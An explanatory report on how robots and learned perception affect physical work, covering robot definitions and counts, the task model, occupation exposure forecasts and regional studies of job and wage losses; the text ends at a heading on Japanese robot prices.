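# Robots and physical work: which jobs autonomy is likely to change for good, and what studies show about displacement and new roles

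## Robots, tasks and what counts as an irrevocable change

Robots are programmable machines that handle objects or move themselves around, and factories have used them since the early 1960s. For most of that time they stood on production lines, welding, painting and lifting. They now also carry goods through warehouses, clean floors, milk cows and drive taxis. Economists and other social scientists have studied what happens to the people who did this work before, and their findings differ by country, industry and method. They disagree about how many jobs disappear or appear when robots arrive, and about what happens to the jobs that remain. Understanding these disagreements requires knowing what counts as a robot, how a machine that takes over one task can change the number of people at work, and when a change in a job is unlikely to be reversed.

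### Industrial robots, service robots and autonomy

The usual definitions come from *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. It defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy that moves around, handles things or positions them. Autonomy is the ability to carry out an intended task without human intervention, based on the machine's current state and what it senses. The *Service Robots* page of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, describes a range of autonomy, from machines that people still interact with as they work to machines that operate without active human intervention.

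An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine with three or more axes that handles, welds or assembles things in production. An axis is a direction in which the machine can turn or slide. Much factory equipment does not qualify because it cannot be reprogrammed. A bottling line that can only fill bottles, for example, is not a robot, however few people it needs. *Engines of Change* (Bělín, 2026), a study of Slovak workers, also excludes conventional assembly lines and single-purpose farm machinery. Research on industrial robots therefore covers only part of automation.

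A service robot does useful work outside industrial production. ISO's examples include cleaning, inspection, cooking and transporting people, so a driverless taxi fits the definition. Since 2021 ISO has treated medical robots as a separate category, but IFR still includes them in its service robot statistics for practical reasons.

The two bodies also differ over remote control. ISO classes a remotely controlled manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot, because it lacks autonomy, while IFR includes some fully remote-operated machines in its service robot figures. This matters for employment because a remotely operated machine still has a worker, who now works at a screen instead of on site.

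### How many robots there are

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Firms installed over 600,000 new robots that year, up 11%. The total grew by about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots must have replaced old ones. IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

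China accounts for most of this growth. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total and about nine times as many as the United States, which came second with almost 38,500. Installations fell by 19% in Japan and by 8% in Germany. About 72% of China's new robots went to electronics, car making, and metal and machinery, based on figures in Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

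Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, allows a fairer comparison between large and small countries. IFR (2026) put the world average at 152 in November, or about one robot for every 66 employees. South Korea had 1,066, or more than one for every ten employees, and Germany had 469.

Figures for service robots are less reliable. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%. Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, ahead of hospitality and cleaning robots. The figures cover one year's sales, not robots in use. They come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry. The sample varies from year to year, and IFR strongly discourages comparing editions.

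At most, these numbers indicate exposure, meaning how much robots could affect an occupation, region or worker, rather than how many jobs have been lost.

### Fixed surroundings and learned perception

Robots gathered in car and electronics plants for a technical reason. A traditional industrial robot follows a task program, a set of instructions for its movements. ISO's draft of its next vocabulary, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), lists several ways to write one. A programmer can push the arm by hand to each position, steer it there with a handheld control called a teach pendant, or write the program on a separate computer. The program holds a series of poses, each a position and orientation in space. In the simplest scheme, pose-to-pose control, the programmer specifies only the poses, not the path between them.

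Such a program runs the same way wherever the part is. If a car door arrives two centimetres too far left, the arm still goes to its programmed pose and welds in the wrong place. So engineers make the surroundings predictable. Clamps hold each door in the same spot, the conveyor stops at the same point every time, and a fence keeps people out of the arm's reach. Automated guided vehicles, the older kind of driverless factory transport, rely on their surroundings in much the same way, following a path set by markers or outside signals.

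A plant pays most of the cost of this preparation however many doors it makes, so robots first paid off where production runs were long and the parts identical. The typical factory uses listed in *The Impact of Robots* (IFR, 2026) still fit this pattern: driving screws into appliances, placing chips on circuit boards, gluing windscreens into car frames, spray painting, grinding and polishing.

A robot depends less on fixed surroundings if it can adjust its motion or force using sensors that observe the world around it, which ISO calls sensory control. With a camera, it can locate the misplaced door and shift its programmed poses by two centimetres. With older vision software, an engineer had to specify in advance what the camera should look for, and a new part or a change in the lighting could mean starting again. Learned perception replaces many of those handwritten rules with a model trained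 on large numbers of examples. The model can often estimate the position and shape of an object that was not among the examples. In learned control, a trained model also produces movement commands, such as how to grip or steer, so the robot doesn't rely on a stored list of poses.

As a result, people need to do less to prepare the surroundings. A robot can pick mixed goods out of a bin, and a vehicle can drive on a street that nobody has cleared for it. The IFR expects robots to spread to new uses, partly because of advances in artificial intelligence, machine vision and sensing, and partly because easier programming lowers the cost of installing them. It also put greater autonomy through AI first in its list of trends for 2026 (The Robot Report, *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026*, 2026).

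IFR represents robot makers, so its optimism warrants some caution. Its remarks on humanoids are more credible because they go against its members' interests. Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, and IFR says most current applications are specialised and often need a remote human operator. It also sees no strong business case for humanoids yet, particularly in industry.

A robot that relies on learned perception estimates where a part is instead of having a clamp hold it in place, and the estimate is sometimes wrong. A dropped parcel hardly matters, but where a mistake could injure someone or stop a production line, the operator may keep a person on hand to step in. That person's wage becomes part of the cost of the machine.

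### The task model

The standard model of robots and employment is the task model, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. It treats production as a collection of tasks, each of which either a person or a machine can do. A task is a single piece of work, such as lifting a box, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Bělín sets out a compact version of the model.

The tasks that go into a product can be ordered on a line from 0 to 1, from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best. In an hour, a machine completes θ(i) units of task i and a worker completes λ(i). If an hour of machine time costs r and an hour of labor costs w, one unit of the task costs r/θ(i) by machine and w/λ(i) by hand. The two costs are equal at some point a on the line. The firm uses machines for tasks below a, where they are cheaper than people, and people are cheaper above it.

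The threshold moves up when wages rise, when robots become cheaper, or when robots get better at tasks further along the line. Learned perception makes robots better at these tasks. A robot that can't find objects has a θ close to zero for picking mixed goods from a bin, so no wage is high enough to make it worth buying. Its price starts to matter once it can find and grip most of the goods.

Bělín also assumes that a product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, so a plant cannot make up for missing welds with extra paint. The labour needed per unit of output is then the sum of the worker time, 1/λ(i), over every task above the threshold. If all tasks take equally long, the number of workers is proportional to output × (1 − a), so robots that take over 30% of the tasks cut the labour needed per unit by 30%.

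The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over a task that people did. If nothing else changed, the number of jobs would fall each time machines took over another task.

Automation lowers a firm's costs, lower prices bring in more customers, and the extra output creates more work in the tasks that people still do. Economists call this the productivity effect. Part of it can occur in industries that have not automated. In its position paper, IFR points out that lower prices raise people's real incomes, and that the resulting spending can create jobs there.

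Demand for labour also rises when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, which is called the reinstatement effect. Somebody has to program and repair the robots, and new products and occupations may arise in the longer run. These new tasks extend the upper end of the line past 1. Bělín's basic equations leave this effect out because they hold the range of tasks fixed. He notes that once the range can grow, the model no longer determines whether automation raises or lowers employment and wages.

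The effect on pay is uncertain for a related reason. Workers who stay concentrate on the tasks where they have the greatest advantage over machines, so each of them produces more, which pushes wages up. But they also have fewer kinds of tasks left to do, which reduces demand for their labor. Economists can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger, so they have turned to data, for instance by comparing regions with many robots and regions with few.

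### An invented plant

This example uses invented numbers to show how the effects combine. A plant has 100 workers spread evenly over ten tasks, and robots take over three of the tasks. If output stays the same, the plant now needs 70 workers.

The robots also save money, and the plant passes the saving on as a 10% price cut. If each 1% off the price raises sales by 2% (an elasticity of demand of 2), output rises by 20% and the 70 jobs become 84. Looking after the robots takes another six people, for a total of 90.

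The plant is still ten jobs short, even though sales have grown and new work has appeared. To get back to 100 jobs with six people in maintenance, it would need 94 people in the seven remaining tasks. Output would have to rise by about 34%, since 94/70 is about 1.34, and a 10% price cut would achieve this only if the price elasticity of demand were about 3.4. A single plant may well face demand that responsive, because it can win customers from competitors. Some of its new jobs would then be jobs that its competitors lose, which economists call business stealing, and the industry as a whole would gain less than the plant does.

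The size of the price cut matters a great deal. If wages make up half of the plant's costs, the three tasks account for 15% of total costs, and a 10% saving means that the robots, including upkeep, do those tasks for a third of what the workers cost. If the robots instead cost 87% of what the workers cost, the plant still buys them because they are cheaper, and the same 30 jobs go. But total costs fall by only 2%, and sales rise by only 4%.

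| Invented plant | Robots at a third of the labour cost | Robots at 87% of the labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut | 10% | 2% |
| Jobs before the robots | 100 | 100 |
| Jobs after robots take three tasks | 70 | 70 |
| Jobs after sales grow (elasticity 2) | 84 | about 73 |
| Jobs with six maintenance workers | 90 | about 79 |
| Elasticity needed to return to 100 | about 3.4 | about 17 |

Economists sometimes call the right-hand case "so-so automation". A plant replaces workers as soon as a machine is even slightly cheaper, but its sales grow only in line with the savings. A robot that is barely cheaper than workers therefore displaces as many people as an excellent one would in the same tasks, but brings almost none of the growth that could employ them again. The most impressive machines are not necessarily the most dangerous to jobs, although an excellent robot may go on to take over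 more tasks. A modest subsidy for machinery can also remove many jobs for very little extra output if it makes a machine just cheaper than the workers it replaces.

The example assumes that customers get the whole saving, which makes the outcome for jobs at the plant look better. If the owners kept it as profit, the price would not change, and the plant would end with 76 jobs, made up of the 70 that remained and six in maintenance. The example also understates the jobs that robots create, because it leaves out the people who build them and everyone who finds work because customers or owners spend the savings elsewhere.

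### Changed jobs, vanished jobs and irrevocable change

The same total of 90 jobs can result from very different changes to individual jobs. If each of the 100 workers used to do all ten tasks every day, the robots have taken over three-tenths of everyone's work. The job still exists with a different mix of tasks, and the plant needs fewer people to do it. If each worker instead did one task all day, 30 people have lost all their work, and the other 70 may hardly notice a difference.

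IFR argues that robots replace labour "but not jobs", because most jobs combine many duties and robots can fully take over only some of them. This fits a plant where every worker does every task, but not one where each worker has a single task, and a production line that splits work into small repeated steps is closer to the second case. Whether robots change many jobs a little or end a few altogether therefore depends heavily on how the employer divided the work before the robots arrived.

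A job has changed when somebody still holds it but some of its tasks are gone and others may have been added. A job has vanished when too few tasks remain to fill a working day and the employer drops them or gives them to someone else. A job can vanish in one plant while the occupation continues elsewhere. It can also vanish without a dismissal, because a plant can reduce its workforce by not replacing people who retire or leave.

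Some of these changes are easy to reverse. If a robot breaks down or its maker goes bankrupt, a manager may be able to put people back on the task the next morning. Others are practically permanent. The working definition that separates them here is this report's own. A change in a job counts as irrevocable when all of the following are true:

- People have stopped doing the job's core task, the one that the job mainly exists for.
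- The employer has rebuilt the workplace around the machine.
- The old way into the job has closed, so that employers no longer hire or train beginners for it.

Each condition makes going back more expensive. When people have only stopped doing a task, they still know how to do it and have somewhere to do it. Once the employer has replaced the workbenches with fences and conveyors, returning to hand work means paying to rebuild the workplace again. Closing the entry route takes the longest to have an effect. Experienced workers can step in for some years after the last apprentice qualifies, but as they retire the skill is lost, and a firm that wanted it back would have to train people with hardly anyone left to teach them. "Irrevocable" here means too expensive to reverse in practice, even if reversal is still possible.

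The definition does not depend on the number of jobs, and it covers jobs that change as well as jobs that disappear. When welders program and inspect welding robots in a hall designed for robots, and can enter the job only with a technical diploma, their work has changed irrevocably, even if the plant employs more of them than before. By contrast, a warehouse may replace a third of its pickers with machines that work in the same aisles, while still hiring beginners for the remaining shifts. The job losses are real, but the warehouse could still return to its old way of working.

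Learned perception complicates the condition about rebuilding. Older industrial robots needed a workplace built around them, so installing one already made the change harder to reverse. A robot that can work in ordinary surroundings needs much less rebuilding, and makers design humanoids to work in places laid out for people. Such a robot could take over a job's core task and leave the building as it was. The employer could then return the robot and hire people again, as long as some people still knew the work.

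## Forecasts made from job descriptions

Most forecasts of how robots will affect employment start from written job descriptions. This lets forecasters make estimates before the robots are in use and cover a whole economy with one set of descriptions. The estimated share of jobs affected is often large, but it varies widely (half in some forecasts, a fifth in others) because forecasters make different choices when converting descriptions into percentages.

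### How an exposure score is built

These forecasts usually use O\*NET, an online database of occupations developed for the US Department of Labor. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) uses a version that covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. O\*NET also rates how much each occupation draws on abilities such as manual dexterity or depth perception.

In the simplest method, the forecaster lists an occupation's tasks, judges which a machine could do, and averages the judgments, giving more weight to tasks that take more time. Averaging the job scores over all workers gives a score for a sector or region. For example, a hypothetical warehouse job might consist of moving pallets (half the time), picking mixed goods (30%) and sorting out damaged deliveries with drivers (20%). If these tasks get scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the job scores 0.65. If 80 people in the warehouse hold this job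 and 20 office staff score 0.1 each, the warehouse scores 0.54.

To turn scores into a headline figure, a forecaster must also choose a cut-off. If every job above 0.6 counts as highly exposed, the forecaster will report that 80% of the jobs in this warehouse are at risk. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 reduces that figure to zero without any change in the work or the robots.

Judging which tasks a machine could do is the weakest part of these forecasts. Forecasters have asked engineers, run surveys, compared job descriptions with patents and, more recently, prompted language models. All of these methods rely on short texts, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* gives reasons to distrust such methods. A task that looks suitable for a machine on paper may depend on physical access, exact execution, reacting in real time, or someone taking responsibility for the outcome.

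### Frey and Osborne's 47%

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the best-known forecast of this kind, estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. The estimate covers software as well as robots, so the high-risk group includes both telemarketers and forklift drivers.

Frey and Osborne first asked what machines still could not do, and settled on three engineering bottlenecks. The one that matters most for physical work is perception and manipulation, which includes finding and handling irregular objects in cluttered places and recovering after a mistake such as dropping something. The other two are creative intelligence, the ability to come up with new and valuable ideas, and social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others. They thought that machines could already do almost anything else, given enough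 data. They also noted that firms can sometimes avoid a bottleneck by changing the work. Kiva Systems, a warehouse-robot maker that Amazon bought in 2012, put barcode stickers on the floor so that its robots could always track their location. Builders can move work from an irregular site into a factory.

With a group of machine-learning researchers, they then hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. For each occupation they took nine O\*NET ratings corresponding to the bottlenecks, including finger dexterity, work in cramped spaces, originality and persuasion. The manual dexterity scale, for instance, runs from screwing in a light bulb, through packing oranges, to performing open-heart surgery.

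A statistical model learned how the labels varied with the nine ratings, then estimated the probability that each of the study's 702 occupations could be automated. It calculated a hidden "automatability" value f for each occupation and converted it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−f), so an f of 0 gives 50% and an f of 2 gives about 88%. The model also allowed for interactions between ratings. For example, one rating can matter only when another is high.

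To check the model, Frey and Osborne hid half of the labels, had it predict them, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The model scored almost 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This shows that their labels followed consistently from the ratings, but whether the labels were correct could not be checked, because there was no record of occupations that machines had actually taken over.

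Frey and Osborne classed 47% of employment, or about 65 million of the 138 million jobs they covered, as high risk, meaning the occupation had at least a 70% probability of automation. Another 19% was at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The high-risk group included most workers in transport and logistics, most office support workers, and production workers. Frey and Osborne thought machines could take over these occupations in "perhaps a decade or two". They considered only the displacement effect on the mix of jobs that existed in 2010, and did not forecast how many people would be out of work.

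### Whole occupations or single tasks

Two people with the same job title often do different tasks. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn raised this objection in 2016, arguing that many workers in supposedly high-risk occupations spend part of their time on tasks that machines can't do. When they scored the tasks that workers themselves reported, only about 9% of jobs across 21 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, came out at high risk. A later OECD study also assessed individual tasks, using a 2015 survey of skills. According to a summary on the Center for Jobs website, it put 14% of jobs in 32 countries at a 70% or higher chance of automation, and a further 32% at somewhat lower risk.

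The 70% cut-off explains part of the gap. A few tasks that are hard to automate are enough to put a job below it, so scoring tasks moves many jobs from the top group into the middle. The OECD's two groups together contain 46% of jobs, close to Frey and Osborne's 47%. The match is partly luck, given the different countries and methods, but it suggests that the estimates differ less in how much work machines could do than in how that work is spread across people.

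The task-based reply also has a weakness, because it assumes that employers will keep the same tasks grouped into each job. If machines take over part of everyone's work, as in the invented plant, the employer may need fewer people even though no single job scored above 70%.

A document on artificial intelligence from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, 2026) cites another OECD figure: occupations at the highest risk account for 27% of employment on average. This figure again counts whole occupations, so the difference between 14% and 27% is not evidence of a rise in risk.

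### Scores made for robots

In 2019, the economist Michael Webb used patents to measure occupations' exposure to robots separately from their exposure to software. He extracted verb-noun pairs from the titles of robot patents and looked for the same pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. If many robot patents mention welding parts, for example, an occupation whose tasks include welding parts gets a high score. The method doesn't require a panel of experts, and it is based on inventions that their inventors thought worth protecting.

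Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) point out in *How exposed is work to robotics?* that the patents behind Webb's score reflect the robots of past decades, which were mostly programmed machines for repetitive factory tasks. The score is therefore better suited to explaining what happened to welders than to forecasting how learned perception will affect drivers.

Sartor and colleagues tried to look ahead instead. From 78 documents on robotics they compiled a list of 16 capabilities, such as grasping, moving over terrain and planning a route. They had a language model rate, from 0 to 4, how closely each capability relates to each of O\*NET's 52 human abilities. After dividing the ratings by four, they added them up over the 16 capabilities, which gives every ability a number R between 0 and 16. Spatial orientation has the highest R, at 11.75, and written expression the lowest, at 0.31. An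 occupation's exposure is the weighted average of these numbers:

exposure = Σ(R × w) / Σw

The weight w is the ability's importance in the occupation multiplied by the level the occupation requires. Lorry driving requires a lot of spatial orientation and little written expression, so it gets a high score.

In a ranking of 774 occupations by exposure to robots, pile-driver operators came first, forklift and tractor operators sixth, and lorry drivers seventh. Telemarketers came 772nd, although Frey and Osborne had given them a 99% chance of computerisation. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, the ranking is almost the reverse of a ranking by exposure to language models. Exposure to robots is higher in occupations where pay is lower and employers ask for less education.

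When the researchers repeated the ratings with a second language model, the ranking barely changed. But they had told both models to assume that the robot already has the relevant capability, so sewing machine operators rank second whether or not any robot can yet handle limp cloth reliably. Sartor and colleagues call their index an upper bound and advise using it only as a ranking.

### Where the forecasts agree

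In February 2026 the forecasting firm Oxford Economics published estimates for physical automation alone. It assessed more than 800 occupations by what people do in them and whether suitable machines are available. CBS News' *20% of U.S. jobs are highly vulnerable to robots and automation* reports that the firm rated about 20% of US jobs as highly vulnerable over the next two decades. "Highly vulnerable" means that technology able to replace most or all of the job's functions is already on sale.

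Transport and logistics had the largest share of jobs at risk, around 60%. Industry Today's *Half of Manufacturing Jobs Face Automation Risk* (2026) gives 51.1% for manufacturing, with routine production, warehousing and material handling the most exposed. Nico Palesch, who wrote the report, gave Benzinga figures of 47.2% for accommodation and catering, 40.2% for retail, 35.1% for extraction and 31.0% for wholesale. The national figure is much lower because the jobs at risk are concentrated in a few sectors.

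*What work can robots do?* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, scores what robots can do today. It rates driving and warehouse jobs as highly exposed. It rates nursing and general repair as much less exposed, because current robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled surroundings. In 2025, the McKinsey Global Institute also placed care, repair and building work among the jobs that are harder to automate. McKinsey's *Robots on the rise* names warehouse work, retail operations and chemical processing among the activities that general-purpose robots could take over, though such robots may take years to develop.

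The forecasts agree on driving, warehouse work and factory production. They use quite different methods, which makes the agreement more believable, but most of them rely on O\*NET's job descriptions and could share its errors.

The forecasts differ on construction and repair. In the index by Sartor and colleagues, construction and extraction is the most exposed of the 22 groups, and installation and repair is not far behind. Frey and Osborne also gave high probabilities to much construction work, partly because they expected builders to prefabricate more in factories. McKinsey is more cautious about both building and repair, and Anthropic about repair. The main reason is that some forecasters assume robots will have the kinds of abilities roboticists are trying to build, while others consider only what robots can do now. Repair uses those abilities, so it scores high under the first assumption.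 It scores low under the second because a repairer works in a different cramped space every day. If robots become much more dexterous, as recent progress suggests they might, the low scores will move towards the high ones.

Forecasts differ less for care work. Healthcare support scores almost exactly average on the Sartor index, well below the other physical groups, and caring for others is one of the nine ratings that Frey and Osborne used to identify bottlenecks to automation.

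### An old forecast and the jobs that followed

Frey and Osborne's forecast is old enough to test. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared the forecast's scores with official US figures on jobs and pay from 2019 to 2024 for the 70 occupations they could match.

| Risk group in 2013 | Occupations | Average change in jobs | Average change in pay |
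|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (30% to under 70%) | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | +8% | +22% |

At first sight, the forecast was reasonably accurate, since jobs grew only in the low-risk group. Average pay hardly changed in any of the groups after adjusting for US consumer prices, which rose by about 23% over the same years.

These are simple averages, so a tiny occupation counts as much as a huge one. The number of fashion and photographic models rose by 131%, and Frey and Osborne had given that occupation a 98% chance of computerisation. Leaving it out lowers the average for the high-risk group to about −6%, the same as for the moderate group. The 70 occupations come from a list of the 80 most and least open to help from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, so they are not a random sample. Lorry drivers and cashiers, for example, are not among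 them.

The physical occupations varied enormously.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Jobs, 2019–24 | Pay, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers of production workers | 66% | −45% | +31% |
| Helpers of roofers | 72% | −42% | +26% |
| Foundry mould and core makers | 67% | −28% | +27% |
| Machine feeders | 93% | −26% | +30% |
| Logging equipment operators | 79% | −13% | +24% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | −8% | +36% |
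| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 69% | −8% | +35% |
| Packaging and filling machine operators | 98% | −2% | +30% |
| Roofers | 90% | +5% | +25% |
| Hazardous materials removal workers | 53% | +14% | +17% |
| Forklift and other industrial truck drivers | 93% | +28% | +26% |

Machine feeders and forklift drivers had the same estimated probability of automation, but the number of machine feeders fell by a quarter while the number of forklift drivers rose by more than a quarter. Frey and Osborne had described forklifts as "imminently automatable" in 2013, and the technology may well have been close, but employers kept hiring drivers.

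Some of the losses probably had little to do with machines. Jobs for dishwashers and cleaners fell by 8% while their pay rose by more than a third, which looks more like a shortage of workers than a drop in demand for them. The fall in helpers matters because a helper's job is often a beginner's way into a trade, and the loss of that entry route is one of the conditions for irrevocable change. But the number of roofers rose while their helpers disappeared, which robots are unlikely to explain. Employers who were short of roofers may have promoted their helpers sooner.

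Broady and colleagues also give totals for the 35 occupations with the least use for Copilot, most of which are manual. These occupations had 3.97 million jobs in 2019 and 3.91 million in 2024, a fall of just over 1%. Almost all of the change between those years came from the pandemic, with jobs falling by 9.5% in 2020 and later recovering.

The paper shows that a high score is a bad guide to whether a particular occupation will shrink in the next few years. It can't show that Frey and Osborne misjudged the technology, because it covers only five years, including a pandemic, while their forecast was for "a decade or two", and it has no data on where anyone installed robots. Other forecasts from job descriptions have done no better. In a separate paper on AI and the labour market, researchers at Anthropic describe a well-known attempt to score which jobs could move abroad. It marked about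 a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but ten years later employment in most of them was still growing healthily.

The scores look more useful over a longer period. Anthropic's robot study finds that over the past 50 years, the more exposed a job was to robots, the more its wages and employment fell relative to other jobs. This is only a correlation, and many of the same jobs, such as factory assembly, also faced foreign competition and older kinds of machinery.

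### Cost, demand, regulation and timing

Most exposure scores don't compare the cost of robots with the cost of human workers, although the task model depends on that comparison. Anthropic's study found that robots can perform about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which make up 34% of all working hours. Robots can do most of these only in limited settings, and they are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks.

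*Robots can do 74% of physical tasks* (Choi, 2026), iNews24's Korean account of the study, describes packing as one of the few jobs where robots can compete with people. Robots can do 97% of a packer's tasks. A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the results, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing the welder. Even if robots were 20% cheaper, they would be competitive for only 0.8% of working hours.

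Anthropic expects that robots would take 40 years to become competitive in 10% of tasks if their prices keep falling as in the past, which it takes to be about 3% a year. This is hard to reconcile with Oxford Economics' view that a fifth of jobs are highly vulnerable within two decades. Over 40 years, a 3% annual decline makes a robot roughly 70% cheaper. However, Frey and Osborne cited a 2013 estimate that robot prices had been falling by about 10% a year, which would produce the same price cut in less than 12 years. The timing depends largely on which rate is right, and the price of the robot may not be the best thing to extrapolate. Sartor and colleagues note that installing a robot and fitting it into the work are major barriers compared with the cost of the hardware, and learned perception and control should reduce these installation and integration costs.

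The scores also leave out demand. A score describes the work in one job, so it stays the same whether customers want more or less of the product. The number of forklift drivers, for example, can rise even as machines take over some of their work, if the need to move goods grows enough.

Regulation particularly affects some of the most exposed occupations. Driverless taxis already carry passengers, but only where the authorities allow it, and drivers get the same exposure score whether or not their city permits them. Customers who prefer to deal with a person can also slow adoption.

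Palesch does not expect an "imminent jobs collapse". *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions*, published by his firm, Oxford Economics, in March 2026, calls mass unemployment caused by AI improbable. He expects slow change for most employers. He told CBS News that restaurants will hire fewer cashiers as the machines spread, rather than dismiss them all on the first day. This is much easier on current workers than dismissal, but it leaves fewer openings for people looking for a first job. He was more pessimistic about lorry drivers, and thinks a 50-year-old who loses a job to a driverless vehicle is unlikely to find other work that pays as well.

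## Comparisons of regions and industries

To measure how robots affected jobs, economists compare regions and industries that added many robots with those that added few. Exposure scores can't measure this, because an occupation's score stays the same whether or not anyone buys a robot. The main difficulty with the comparisons is that employers choose when to buy. A car plant may buy robots because it has more orders than it can fill, or because it is struggling and wants to save on wages. In both cases the number of jobs might have changed anyway, so anyone making a simple comparison would attribute changes to robots that the robots did not cause.

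### How to measure a region's exposure

Researchers rarely know how many robots each town has. But IFR counts robots by industry, and census data show how many people in each region work in each industry. Researchers combine the two to estimate a region's exposure:

exposure = Σ (industry's share of the region's jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

Suppose 20% of a region's jobs are in car making, which added 20 robots per thousand workers, and 80% are in other industries, which added 0.5. The region's exposure is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 4.4 robots per thousand workers. A neighbouring region without any car plants has an exposure of 0.5. Both calculations use the same robot figures for each industry, so the difference comes entirely from which industries people worked in.

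Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, used this method to compare 722 US commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They subtracted the robots that an industry's growth alone would explain, because those robots have not taken over any new tasks. For example, if an industry starts with 10 robots per thousand workers, grows by 30% and adds 13, it needs 3 of the 13 to keep working in the same way, so only 10 count. In practice the adjustment made little difference, because most industries had few robots in 1993, when the data begin.

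To deal with the problem of employers' choices, they used an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation in robot use. They recalculated each zone's exposure using the robots that the same industries had added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the United States in robotics. An American labor dispute doesn't make Swedish factories buy robots, so if an industry adds robots in both the United States and Europe, the more likely reason is that the robots have improved. For this second measure they also used each zone's mix of industries in 1970, long before most of the robots arrived.

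Zones with one more robot per thousand workers on the European measure had about 1.15 more on the US measure. Their employment rate, here the share of the population with a private-sector job, fell by about 0.45 percentage points relative to other zones. Dividing 0.45 by 1.15 gives a fall of about 0.39 points for each additional US robot per thousand workers.

This method works only if European robot adoption is unrelated to anything else that harmed the same American industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that this may not hold, since a shock such as new foreign competition could hit car makers everywhere at once. They also checked whether the exposed zones were already in decline, and found that between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots were installed, employment and wages there changed much as they did elsewhere.

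### Jobs and wages in US regions, 1990 to 2007

One more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. These local estimates are the right ones for the invented regions.

| Invented region | Exposure | Employment rate | Hourly wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of jobs in car making | 4.4 | −1.7 points | −3.4% |
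| No car making | 0.5 | −0.2 points | −0.4% |

If 60% of people in the car region would have had a job without the robots, about 58.3% have one after the robots arrive. Employment in the region could still have grown over the period, but by less than it would have without them.

The published estimates for the country as a whole are smaller, with each robot per thousand workers lowering the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. They are smaller because a robot in Michigan also makes cars cheaper in Florida, and its owner may live and spend the profits in New York. These benefits reach every zone, so a comparison between zones can't detect them. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to add them, assuming that robots cut costs by about 30% in the tasks they take over and that one robot does the work of three people. They therefore advise more caution with the national figures.

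The United States added about 120,000 robots over the period. The national rate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot gives a total loss of about 400,000 jobs, which would have been over 700,000 at the local rate of about six.

One robot could not plausibly replace six workers by itself, but the estimate of six jobs lost per robot also includes people who lost work because their neighbours had less to spend. Acemoglu and Restrepo found losses in construction, retail and personal services as well as in factories. The largest losses were in manual occupations such as machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders. No other group of occupations clearly grew in the exposed zones, so any jobs created by the productivity effect were mostly elsewhere.

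Both men and women lost jobs, but the estimated fall in the employment rate was larger for men. Men's losses were mainly in manufacturing, while women more often lost jobs in other industries. About three-quarters of the additional people without work had left the labour force rather than looking for another job, and more people claimed retirement and disability benefits. There was some sign that people moved away, but the estimates were imprecise and much smaller than the fall in employment. House prices and rents fell in the exposed zones, which would have made it harder for homeowners to leave.

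### The same industries in 17 countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, which raised productivity by roughly 5% over the whole period. Robots also lowered the industries' output prices. According to the abstract, robots did not significantly reduce total employment, but they did reduce the share of low-skilled workers in it.

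Graetz and Michaels based their instrument on the work industries did in 1980, not on robot adoption abroad. According to an account published by IZA, a labour economics institute in Germany, they identified occupations that robots could later replace and calculated the share of each industry's hours that those occupations made up that year. Industries with a high share went on to add more robots. Before the robots came, productivity in these industries had grown no faster or slower than in others, which makes it more likely that robots caused the later difference in productivity growth.

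"Not significantly" means that the data are consistent with no effect, but also with a modest loss or gain. The comparison also leaves out the shops and builders that lose business when a factory cuts its wage bill, because they belong to other industries. But this omission can't fully explain why the results look better than those for US regions, because Acemoglu and Restrepo also found losses when they compared American industries with each other. Industries that added one more robot per thousand workers paid about 0.9% less in total wages relative to the others, even though the value of their output rose. Robots seem to have had different effects in different countries, and an average over 17 of them doesn't show this.

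### Falling robot prices in Japan

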